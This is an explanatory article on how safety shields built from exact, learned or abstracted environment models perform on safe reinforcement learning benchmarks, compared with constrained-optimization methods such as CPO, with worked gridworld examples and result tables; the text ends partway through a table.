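# How Shields Built from Learned or Abstracted Dynamics Perform on Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks

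## What a shield does and how its safety is measured

In reinforcement learning, a shield checks the actions an agent proposes against a model of its environment and a safety rule, and blocks or replaces the ones that fail. Shields come from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. The first shields for learning agents used models that engineers wrote by hand. Many newer ones fit the model to data or use a simplified version of the environment. Such models can be wrong, so researchers test these shields on benchmarks (grid mazes, Atari games, simulated robots), often alongside safety methods that don't use a shield.

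A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. The standard description of this setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent does not know P at the start, and training adjusts its policy to raise the expected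 return.

Reward alone does not distinguish a clumsy move from a dangerous one, so safety benchmarks add a label that records at every step whether the current state breaks the safety rule. In a driving example from *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), the rule forbids collisions and requires the car to stop whenever the light is red. Robot benchmarks usually express the same information as a cost, a number kept separate from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks where the cost is by default 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other step. In its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a robot incurs cost by entering a marked hazard zone, for instance, or by shifting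 a fragile vase.

### Predict, check, then execute or replace

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, placed a shield inside the learning loop. The shield uses its model to predict the possible outcomes of the actions available in the agent's current state and checks them against the safety rule. Actions that pass reach the environment unchanged. If an action fails, the shield ensures that the environment receives a different one.

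When the environment is random, the check needs a number. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ onward. In words: take this action once, behave as cautiously as possible ever after, and see how likely a violation still is. The shield admits the action if its risk does not exceed a threshold that the user sets. In some states every action exceeds it, and the shield then allows only the least risky.

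There are two places to put this check. A shield that masks actions does its work before the agent chooses: it removes the unsafe actions from the menu, and the agent picks among the rest. That requires a learning algorithm able to handle a menu that changes from step to step. A shield that overrides actions lets the agent choose freely and steps in afterwards, if at all. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. (Alshiekh and colleagues call the two kinds "preemptive" and "post-posed"; Pranger and Könighofer call them pre-shields and post-shields.)

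When a shield replaces an agent's action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The first penalizes the rejected action, so the agent learns to avoid it without ever taking it. The second credits the rejected action with the reward the replacement earned, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing it. Under either option, the shield must stay on after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. Without a penalty, the policy and shield can also work against each other. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) describe a robot whose highest-reward route runs through a forbidden zone, so its policy keeps steering in and the shield keeps braking. They attribute the wide variation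 in returns when they first tested their shield on Safety Gym to this conflict, and they added penalties to the agent's training to fix it.

A shield also needs a replacement for each action it rejects. The replacement can be a fixed action, such as braking, or the safe action that the agent rates highest, which disturbs the agent's behaviour least. In complicated environments, it usually comes from a second policy, called the backup policy, which is trained to keep costs low.

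A shield has to check more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds later the tank may hold 101 litres. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

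A shield's look-ahead horizon is how far ahead it checks. A shield with a finite horizon of n steps aims at bounded safety, meaning that no violation occurs within those n steps. Since certainty is often impossible, Goodall and Belardinelli require bounded safety only with a probability of at least 1 − Δ. A larger Δ gives the agent more freedom to explore but allows a higher risk of violations. Bounded safety does not rule out violations beyond the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that looks two squares ahead and avoids one vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another.

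Goodall and Belardinelli's check also differs from Pranger and Könighofer's in a way that affects the results. It simulates what happens if the agent keeps following its own policy, so a reckless agent triggers the shield even in states where a careful agent could still avoid the danger. Pranger and Könighofer's definition counts those states as safe.

### Where the model comes from

Everything so far takes the model for granted, and how much a shield can promise depends mostly on where that model came from.

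In the classical case, an engineer writes the environment model by hand. The model can be an abstraction, which keeps only what matters for the safety rule. The water tank's abstraction tracks the level and the valve but ignores the energy bill that the agent is trying to cut. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built on such an abstraction has two properties. The first is correctness, meaning that the agent never breaks the rule. The second is minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if a violation could follow under the abstraction. Both results assume that the abstraction is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do. A violation can therefore happen only after the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. If the inflow really reached 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could put 102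 litres in the tank, and the proof would not rule out that violation.

Engineers can relax this requirement by giving a range for any transition probability they can't specify exactly. The result is a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield computed on an abstraction of such a process is sound even if an adversary chooses any probabilities the model allows. The guarantee then covers the real environment as long as the true probabilities lie inside the ranges.

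A shield can use a copy of the simulator instead of the hand-written model. Goodall and Belardinelli describe an earlier method of this type for Atari games, Bounded Prescience Shielding, which queries the game's own simulator to predict what would happen next. These predictions are exact, and bounded safety holds within the horizon wherever a safe path exists. In the worst case, however, the shield has to enumerate every path, which takes a lot of computation. Atari games have up to 18 distinct actions, so a horizon of five steps can require checking about 1.9 million paths for one decision. Outside simulation, there is usually no copy of the environment to query.

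Exact-model shields use the true dynamics, through either a correct hand-written model or a copy of the simulator, and serve as the reference point for other shields. Pranger and Könighofer make such shields easier to build for gridworlds by generating the model automatically from the environment's definition, so the model matches the environment exactly. However, their software lists states one by one, which they note limits it to small state spaces.

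The remaining option is to learn the model from data. Goodall and Belardinelli assume no prior knowledge of the dynamics, only safety labels. Their shield samples possible futures from a world model, a neural network that predicts the future in a compressed internal state. They acknowledge that this loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding, but they prove a probabilistic bound that holds if the learned transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones. The backup policy is also learned. In their 2024 paper, they point out that once the shield has rejected an action, safety depends on the backup policy having converged, which it has not done early in training.

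A small gridworld illustrates this loss. An agent stands beside a pool of lava, and if it steps along the edge, it slips into the lava with probability 0.1. The shield allows a risk of at most 0.05. (Pranger and Könighofer use the same slip probability in one of their test mazes, with much stricter thresholds.) A shield with an exact model computes a risk of at least 0.1, so it always blocks the step.

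The shield can estimate this probability by dividing the number of slips by the number of tries. It then wrongly permits the step whenever the estimate is at or below the 0.05 threshold. After 20 tries, this happens if the agent has slipped at most once, which has a 39% chance. That includes a 12% chance (0.9 to the power 20) that the agent has not slipped at all, which makes the estimated risk zero. With 100 tries, the chance of wrongly permitting the step falls to about 6%, but by then the agent has fallen into the lava about ten times.

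Overly cautious errors tend to persist. Suppose the true slip probability is only 0.02, so the shield should allow the step. In about 6% of cases the agent will still have slipped at least twice in its 20 tries, and the shield will block the step. The agent then never takes it again, so no new data arrive and the estimate stays wrong. If the shield wrongly allows a step, the resulting slips eventually correct the estimate. Over a long run, a learned shield of this simple kind will therefore tend to lose its dangerous errors, though only after some violations, and keep the ones that only lower the return.

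### Limiting the average instead

The main alternative to shielding builds safety into the training objective. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost function and a limit added. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. The task is to

maximize J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

When there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit, and a policy must meet all of them. Some papers discount costs as they discount rewards. Safety Gym's evaluation instead sums costs without discounting over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), so a limit of 25 means at most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average.

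A Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. Training maximizes J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), where λ, the multiplier, says how much return one unit of cost is worth, and λ itself moves during training. In the version that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used as a baseline, the update is

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (C(π) − d)),

with α a small step size. If the limit is 25, the current policy costs 40 per episode and α is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 and unsafe steps become a little more expensive; if the policy costs 10, λ falls by the same amount. This works like a thermostat, and it has a thermostat's lag. The price goes up only after the agent has overspent. Achiam and colleagues saw the cost spike in one of their tasks when the agent, a four-legged robot, discovered how to run, faster than the price could follow. Starting with a very high λ prevented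 violations in their simplest tasks, but it could cut the return substantially. Theory guarantees that the constraint holds for the policy at convergence and says nothing about the policies along the way.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which the same paper proposed, tries to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. At each update, it looks for the policy that most improves the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost under d and staying close to the old policy. It solves this problem afresh each time, with no penalty weight carried over from earlier updates. Two policies count as close if their average KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, is at most δ. The policies within this distance form the trust region. CPO needs this restriction because it estimates the new policy's cost from data gathered by the old one, and the estimates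 become less reliable as the two policies diverge. If the current policy exceeds the limit by so much that no policy in the trust region meets it, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this problem has a cost of at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still introduces CPO by its worst-case bounds at each update. Putting numbers in shows how loose this one can be. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it permits a discounted cost 140 above the limit, although no policy could run up more than 100 if each step costs at most 1. What CPO achieves is therefore an empirical matter. In the 2017 experiments, with five or ten random seeds per task,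 it held costs near the limit more steadily than the Lagrangian baseline did. Later work was less kind. On Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that CPO did poorly next to Lagrangian methods, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces such trouble to approximation errors, which force CPO to spend extra steps recovering from violations.

Both kinds of constrained method control an average. An agent meets a limit of 25 if it takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or if it takes 100 in every fourth episode and none in the others. These methods never forbid a particular action. A shield checks each action separately and applies the same standard however few violations the agent has had. Goodall and Belardinelli note that their own goal, as few violations as possible, corresponds to a constrained problem with the limit set to zero or to the minimum the environment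 permits.

Over a whole episode, the chance of a violation can exceed a shield's threshold. The risk calculation assumes that the agent acts cautiously after the present action, but at the next step it may take another action with a risk of 0.05. Twenty such actions in a row carry a 64% chance of at least one violation.

### Counting violations

Studies of the two approaches tend to report different measures. Training violations are the total number of unsafe steps over the whole training run. The violation rate per step is that total divided by the number of steps. Episodic cost is the sum of costs in one episode, and papers usually average both this cost and the return over episodes of the trained policy. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark papers compare algorithms only on the return and cost of the final policy. That is sensible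 for a system that trains in simulation and is deployed afterwards, but it omits violations during training, which shields are mainly meant to prevent.

The choice of safety measure can change which agent looks safer. For example, a hypothetical shielded agent and a hypothetical constrained agent both train in episodes of 1,000 steps. The shielded agent commits 10 violations in every episode because its model is slightly faulty. The constrained agent commits 100 violations in each of its first 200 episodes and 1 in each episode after that.

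| Agent | Training episodes | Training violations | Violations per step | Final episodic cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 10 | 15 |
| Constrained | 1,000 | 20,800 | 0.021 | 1 | 12 |
| Constrained, longer run | 4,000 | 23,800 | 0.006 | 1 | 12 |

After 1,000 episodes each, the shielded agent has caused half as many training violations as the constrained agent, but the constrained agent ends with a tenth of the shielded agent's cost. If the constrained agent trains four times as long, its violation rate falls below the shielded agent's, although its total number of violations rises. With equal training, the two totals would be the same at 2,200 episodes, and the constrained agent would have the lower total after any longer run.

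Ray and colleagues knew of this weakness when they recommended the rate as the measure of safety during training. They chose it because it counts all the harm done and allows some comparison between runs of unequal length. They warned that averaging over a much longer run can hide a bad start, and noted that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

They proposed ranking any agent over the cost limit below every agent under it. Among agents that meet the limit after equal training, one beats another if it is better on return or violation rate and at least as good on the other. In the table's two 1,000-episode runs, both agents meet a limit of 25 and the shielded one has the better return and violation rate, but the shielded agent does not meet a limit of 5.

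## Finite-state shields on gridworlds and small discrete tasks

A gridworld is a small map of tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. It has few enough states to list, so a program can compute the whole shield as a lookup table before the agent moves. Researchers have tested shields built from exact models and from models learned from data on such tasks.

### Computing the table

Suppose an agent has to walk along a ledge, three rows deep, above a pool of lava. The row furthest from the lava is dry, and the other two are icy. The agent can walk along any row. It can also try to step from an icy row to the next row away from the lava, or step from the dry row back into the middle one. On ice, whatever it tries, the agent has a 0.1 probability of sliding one row towards the lava instead.

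The computation starts from a list of states and transitions. Only the agent's row affects safety, so the abstraction leaves out the distance covered and needs just four states (edge, middle, dry and lava). Some rules depend on the past. The water tank's valve, for example, must hold each setting for three seconds, so the program has to add the number of seconds since the valve last moved to the state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles such rules in general by pairing each environment state with the state of a small automaton that tracks progress towards a breach.

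Next, the program needs the quantity m from the risk formula given earlier, and it builds m up one step of horizon at a time. Write m_k(s) for the version that counts only violations within k steps of s. Then

m_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise;

risk_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m_{k−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′;

m_k(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the smallest risk_k(s, a) over all actions a.

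At k = 0 only the lava has a value of 1. The program then fills in one horizon after another, each from the one before, and if it continues until the numbers stop changing, it has the risk over an unlimited horizon. For the ledge this gives:

| Horizon | Edge, walk along | Edge, step away | Middle, walk along | Middle, step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
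| 3 | 0.190 | 0.109 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Unlimited | 0.199 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

The two edge moves look equally bad over a one-step horizon, because the risk of another slide from staying on the edge appears only at the second step.

Finally, the program compares each risk with the threshold and stores the actions that pass. With the unlimited horizon, lower thresholds keep the agent farther from the lava. At a threshold of 0.05, the agent may walk freely in the middle row. On the edge, both moves exceed the threshold, and the shield allows only the less risky one, stepping away. At 0.02, the agent can cross the middle row but can't walk along it. At 0.01, it can't leave the dry row, because stepping into the middle carries a risk of 0.011.

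Some shields compare each action with the safest one available instead of a fixed threshold. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), the shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below 0.95 times that of the safest action. On the edge of the ledge, with a horizon of two, walking along has a 0.81 chance of staying safe and stepping away has 0.90. Since 0.95 × 0.90 is 0.855, the shield blocks walking along. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it permits riskier actions when even the safest one is risky.

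### Exact models

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields in 2017 without probabilities. They treated the environment as an opponent that may pick any transition the model allows, so the recursion uses the worst case over next states instead of a sum, and every value is 0 or 1. On the ledge, both icy rows get a 1 because the opponent can always choose the slide, so the agent must stay on the dry row. When every route carries some tiny risk, this kind of shield blocks almost everything.

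Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, restored the probabilities to the model. They used formal verification to compute the risk of each decision within the part of the model that matters for safety, and tested the approach on the arcade game Pac-Man and a scenario with service robots. They reported that learning needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes. That result concerns learning speed, and later work on safety was less encouraging. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that thresholds on single actions do not limit the probability of an accident over a whole run, as in the earlier example of twenty risky steps in a row.

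Heck and colleagues also prove that no better shielding rule removes the difficulty entirely. In their counterexample, a coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the safety requirement accepts a probability of death of up to 0.5. A policy that opens the deadly door in only one room meets the requirement, but one that opens it in both always dies. When the agent reaches for a deadly door, the shield can't tell which policy the agent is following. Blocking the door may interfere with a safe policy, while allowing the deadly door in both rooms gives up the guarantee. So a shield for probabilistic safety can't both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. Heck and colleagues' shields keep the guarantee and become more permissive as they process logged histories of past decisions, though they may need a great many histories.

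Exact shields also work when the agent observes only part of the state. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only the shielded agents never broke the safety rule. The researchers also switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. Agents whose shield was removed gradually performed much like those with a permanent shield. They had evidently learned much of the shielded behaviour, but nothing guarantees that they keep to it without the shield.

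The most recent exact-model results come from Pranger and Könighofer, whose software library, TempestPy, computes a shield and attaches it to a standard training loop. They added slippery tiles and moving characters to MiniGrid, a popular set of gridworlds, and called the extension MiniGridSafe. They trained the unshielded agents with ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small updates, and the shielded agents with a variant of PPO that accepts an action mask. They ran each setting five times.

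In Pranger and Könighofer's cliff task, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south depending on the tile's tilt. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. The shields used an infinite horizon and a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001. With both thresholds, the agents reached high reward early in training and caused only a few violations. The unshielded agents also ended with a reasonable reward, but they kept falling into the lava throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer present these results as curves and don't give the total number of violations or the training length in the text, so it is unclear how much safer the 0.001 threshold was than 0.01.

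Some violations remain even when the shield works as intended. A positive threshold permits a little risk at every step, and a slide can carry the agent to a tile where every action exceeds the threshold and the shield can only pick the least risky one. The second task had a threshold of zero. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling character, which was modeled as an opponent making the worst possible moves for the agent. The shielded agent learned quickly and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded agent never found an effective way to avoid it, and its captures rose steadily.

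### Learning which safe action to take

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a correct safety controller is given and use a learned model to choose well among the actions it permits. Their agent runs Dyna-Q, which keeps a table of the expected return of each action in each state and updates it from both real steps and steps simulated with the learned model.

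The shield checks whether the agent's current policy stays safe for the next N steps, and the agent continues if it does. Otherwise, the program copies the part of the table that covers nearby states and practices on the copy, with the safety controller correcting every unsafe move. The agent then acts on the updated copy. The original table stays unchanged because the obstacle may be temporary.

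Jin and colleagues trained the agent for at most 2,000 episodes on 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 grids, then altered the grid and tested the agent without further training. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route, and in the other, a gate that was open during training stayed shut until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps to the goal divided by the fewest possible, and the computing time per step, both averaged over six starting cells for each grid.

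| Method | Blocked route: steps ÷ optimum | Blocked route: seconds per step | Gate: steps ÷ optimum | Gate: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q, no shield | collides | – | collides | – |
| Dyna-Q, retrained on the altered grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Shield that only stops the agent | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
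| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

Increasing the look-ahead from N = 0 to N = 1 makes the most difference, because the agent finds a way round the new obstacles instead of circling in front of them and never arriving. A second step shortens the path by less than two percentage points and, on the blocked route, increases computing time by half. The simple stopping shield does best on the gate task only because the gate opens soon. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed shut until step 7 or later, walking round would be better.

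The supplied controller guarantees safety, so the paper reports no violation counts. It also doesn't give the number of seeds, although the agent sometimes acts at random. The study shows that a learned model can recover some of the return lost to a crude backup action.

### Learning the safety model from traces

In two studies from 2022, the agent starts without a model of what is dangerous. Both studies record traces, the sequences of actions and observations from training, and use them to build a finite automaton that predicts which actions lead to danger.

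Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, arrange the traces into a tree in which sequences that begin alike share a branch. An algorithm then merges points in the tree whose futures don't contradict each other. Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried in a given situation, based on what happened when it tried that action in one that looks the same. With little data, few contradictions appear, so the standard algorithm merges too many points and marks safe actions as dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a long enough stretch of identical continuation. Actions with no data count as safe.

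The resulting automaton has no probabilities. It treats chance as an opponent's move, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, and the authors removed from their tasks any randomness that the shield couldn't observe. They compared the shield with ordinary reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an earlier shield that also learns a model but doesn't merge states, on seven tasks with 30 runs each. For the four tasks with small discrete observation spaces, the table gives the mean reward of the best controller from each run and, after the slash, the share of its test episodes without violations.

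| Task | Observations | Training steps | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 714 | 500,000 | 918.89 / 1.00 | 919.81 / 1.00 | 921.81 / 1.00 |
| Grid with a second robot | 625 | 100,000 | 0.37 / 0.80 | 0.46 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.73 |
| Taxi | 500 | 200,000 | −147.61 / 0.57 | −139.62 / 0.67 | −92.93 / 1.00 |
| Cliff walk | 48 | 200,000 | −69.13 / 1.00 | −66.00 / 1.00 | −65.93 / 1.00 |

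During training, the dynamic shield had the fewest episodes with a violation on all seven tasks, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Compared with no shield, the number fell by about 77% on a car-racing task and by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, on the 5 × 5 grid with a second, randomly moving robot. Over 100,000 steps on that grid, an episode still failed roughly every 18 steps with the shield, compared with every 14 without it. The final controller there was also worse than both alternatives in reward and safety. Waga and colleagues attribute this to generalization, because by blocking moves that resembled bad ones, the shield probably blocked useful exploration too. The shield also lengthened training runs by up to two and a half hours.

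Tappler and colleagues also condense traces into an automaton, but they merge two points if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their futures, and they estimate each transition's probability from its counts. Before merging, they reduce each observation to the type of terrain under the agent and the directions in which a neighbouring tile is a pit. Data from tiles that match on both can then be pooled, so twenty tries of a risky move may come from twenty different places on the map. The result is a Markov decision process, and the recursion runs on it as before, with a horizon of two steps.

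Training consists of 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, with at most 200 steps per episode. After each round, the program learns a new model from all the data so far and builds a new shield. The first shield permits every action. In later rounds, untried actions count as harmless so that the agent can still explore. For the final shield, which stays on after training, Tappler and colleagues propose counting untried actions as violations instead.

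The tests used 24 slippery grids in three layouts and eight sizes, with 30 repetitions each. The baseline was the same tabular Q-learning agent without a shield. Falling into a pit ended the episode with a reward of −100, and reaching the goal gave a reward of +100.

In the zigzag layout, the direct route runs over slippery tiles next to pits. On the three smallest zigzag grids, the shield made no visible difference. On the fourth, the agents' average return began near −100 with or without a shield, which means nearly every episode ended in a pit. The shielded agents started to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded ones after about twice as many. The shielded agents' initial delay comes from learning the shield, which can't block a fall until the data contain enough falls. On the two largest grids, the unshielded agent still didn't reach the goal consistently after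 30,000 episodes.

In the layout with walls, the shield again made hardly any difference on the three smallest grids. On the largest, the shielded agent reliably reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agent did not do so within 30,000. In the third layout, where shortcuts cross slippery tiles, the shield had almost no effect at any grid size, perhaps because the pits were further from the best route.

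Tappler and colleagues explain the wall-grid results by the size of the learned model. On the three small grids, where the shield didn't help, the automaton had slightly more states than the grid had tiles. Stripping the observations had made different tiles look the same, and the algorithm had to add states to keep their histories apart. On the larger grids the automaton had fewer states than the grid had tiles, and the shield helped more as that gap grew. This is the best evidence in these studies for learning an abstraction instead of the full dynamics, though it comes from one layout in eight sizes. The results are less clear on the largest zigzag grid, where the gap in violations between the best and worst runs stayed wide until the end of training. They suspect that some of the learned models missed something relevant to safety.

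None of the studies by Pranger and Könighofer, Jin and colleagues, Waga and colleagues or Tappler and colleagues includes a constrained-optimization baseline. In the MiniGridSafe tasks and in Tappler's grids, the unshielded agent learns about danger from a fixed penalty, which is a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier. An agent that increased this penalty whenever it fell too often might have had far fewer violations, though it would still have had to fall before it could learn to avoid falling.

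### Fitting ranges instead of single probabilities

In the earlier lava example, a shield that trusted an estimate from 20 tries wrongly approved the dangerous step in 39% of cases. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with a set of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence. The data may come from earlier runs or from a simulator. The recursion then gains an opponent who picks the worst member of each set:

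β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the minimum over actions a of the maximum over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) × β(s′).

Suppose a simple version of the shield approves the step only if a 95% upper confidence bound on the slip probability is at most 0.05. It then can't approve the step until the agent has tried it at least 59 times, even if none of them slips. A step with a true slip probability of 0.1 has only a 0.2% chance of going 59 tries without a slip. The drawback is that the shield also blocks harmless steps more often. If the true slip probability is 0.02, this shield approves the step after 200 tries in only about 63% of cases, whereas the shield that uses its estimate directly approves it after 20 tries in about 94%.

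The method also makes the shield track a violation budget, the total probability of a breach that the user accepts. The agent starts with this budget, and with each action it must state how much will be left in every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the worst-case average of those amounts is no higher than the current budget and none of them is lower than that state's β. The limit therefore covers the whole run instead of resetting at every step. This also offers a way around the two-room puzzle. An agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other before the coin lands, which gives the shield the information it lacked in the proof by Heck and colleagues. The paper also proves the converse of the soundness result described earlier, that the shield admits every policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities.

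In its experiments, the shields kept the agent safe in environments with unknown dynamics, and the return recovered as the number of samples grew, whereas shields built on single estimates could break the safety requirement. Its guarantee does not cover data collection, so gathering samples in the real environment exposes the agent to hazards such as lava without that protection.

### Checking a learned shield against the exact one

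On a gridworld the true transition probabilities are known, so a researcher can run the shield's recursion on both the learned model and the true one and compare the two tables action by action. The comparison shows which actions the learned shield wrongly permits or blocks, and how large each error is, without waiting for an accident.

On the ledge, suppose the learned model puts the slip probability at 0.05 when it is really 0.1. The agent has to slide twice to reach the lava from the middle row, so halving the slip probability cuts the estimated risk of walking along that row to about a quarter of its true value, from 0.021 to 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the learned shield allows the agent into the middle row, while the exact shield keeps it out. The error in the risk is therefore larger than the factor-of-two error in the slip probability, and for a dangerous state three slides away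 the model would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

Neither Waga and colleagues nor Tappler and colleagues ran this comparison, which could settle questions that their results leave open. If an exact shield with the same two-step horizon and threshold had shown an equally wide spread of violations on the largest zigzag grid, the learned models would not be the cause, and the horizon and the threshold would be the next things to check. MiniGridSafe now generates the exact model automatically, which removes most of the work. Constrained methods can also be compared with an exact optimum, because with so few states and actions, linear programming gives the highest return that any policy can achieve under a given cost limit.

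## World-model shields on an image gridworld and a cliff-driving task

A shield can use a lookup table or a small automaton when a program can list the situations an agent may face. An agent that sees its surroundings as 64 × 64-pixel colour images meets far too many different inputs to list. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) reports the first test of a shield that uses a learned world model instead. The method is called latent shielding because the shield checks for danger in the model's compressed internal state, or latent state.

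### Checking predicted futures

He and colleagues started from Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from its experience and trains its policy on futures the model predicts. Given a latent state and an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward. Each prediction includes a random draw, so the same action can lead to different futures.

They added a classifier that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. They train it alongside the rest of the model, using the environment's safety labels, and weight errors on violations three times as heavily as errors on safe steps.

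When the agent proposes an action, the model predicts N futures of H steps. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's policy plus random noise. A future counts as unsafe if the classifier labels any state in it unsafe. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield rejects the action and tries the others until one passes. If none passes, the agent acts at random instead of following a trained backup policy.

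He and colleagues list a threshold of 0.15 and, for the cliff task, only 10 futures per check, so the shield rejects an action when at least two futures are unsafe. Small samples cause errors even if the world model is perfect. If an action really leads to a violation in 30% of futures, twice the threshold, ten draws contain at most one unsafe future about 15% of the time, and the shield lets the action through. It also blocks an acceptable action with a 10% risk about 26% of the time. (The paper is inconsistent about these settings. Its running text mentions 20 futures on the cliff task and, on the grid, a threshold that falls from 0.5 to 0.125 during training.)

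When a violation occurs or the shield intervenes, a fixed punishment replaces the reward in the training data. The world model learns to predict this punishment, and the policy learns to avoid it. He and colleagues don't report its size. Their pseudocode also stores the rejected action with the outcome of the action that replaced it. This may be a notation error, but if their code did the same, each intervention added a false transition to the model's training data.

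An untrained classifier might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then reject every action, so the agent would gather little useful experience. He and colleagues therefore use a shield introduction schedule, which leaves the shield off until the model has had time to learn. They recommend switching it on when the classifier's error stops falling, but their experiments switched it on at fixed episode counts.

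### The two tasks

In the Visual Grid World, the agent sees an image of a grid and can move in four directions or stay put. It earns 100 points for reaching a target and loses 40 for entering a red square, 10 for standing still and 1 for any other step. Its moves always succeed, and an episode lasts 500 steps. One version uses the same grid in every episode, and the other generates a new grid for each one. The shield looked two steps ahead. It was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until the 20th, on in every second episode until the 30th, and always on after that.

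In Cliff Driver, a car starts 10 units from the edge of a cliff and has 20 steps to get as close as it can without going over. The agent observes the car's distance from the edge and its speed, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The car can't reverse. At each step, the controls stick with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, in which case the car repeats its previous action. The reward per step rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the edge, and is −5 once the car has gone over. The shield looked six steps ahead and started after 60 episodes, the first 50 of which used random actions.

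He and colleagues compared their agent with Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with Bounded Prescience Shielding, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which learns no model. Bounded Prescience Shielding queries a copy of the simulator and serves here as the exact-model shield. The three Dreamer agents trained for the same number of steps, which is not given in the text. CPO trained for twice as long on the grids and five times as long on the cliff, with a cost limit of 5 on the grids and 0 on the cliff.

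The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses. Test figures are per episode, and training violations are totals for the whole run.

| Task | Measure | World-model shield | No shield | Exact-model shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Test reward | 15,067 (434) | 13,148 (249) | 12,468 (620) | −2,925 (1,065) |
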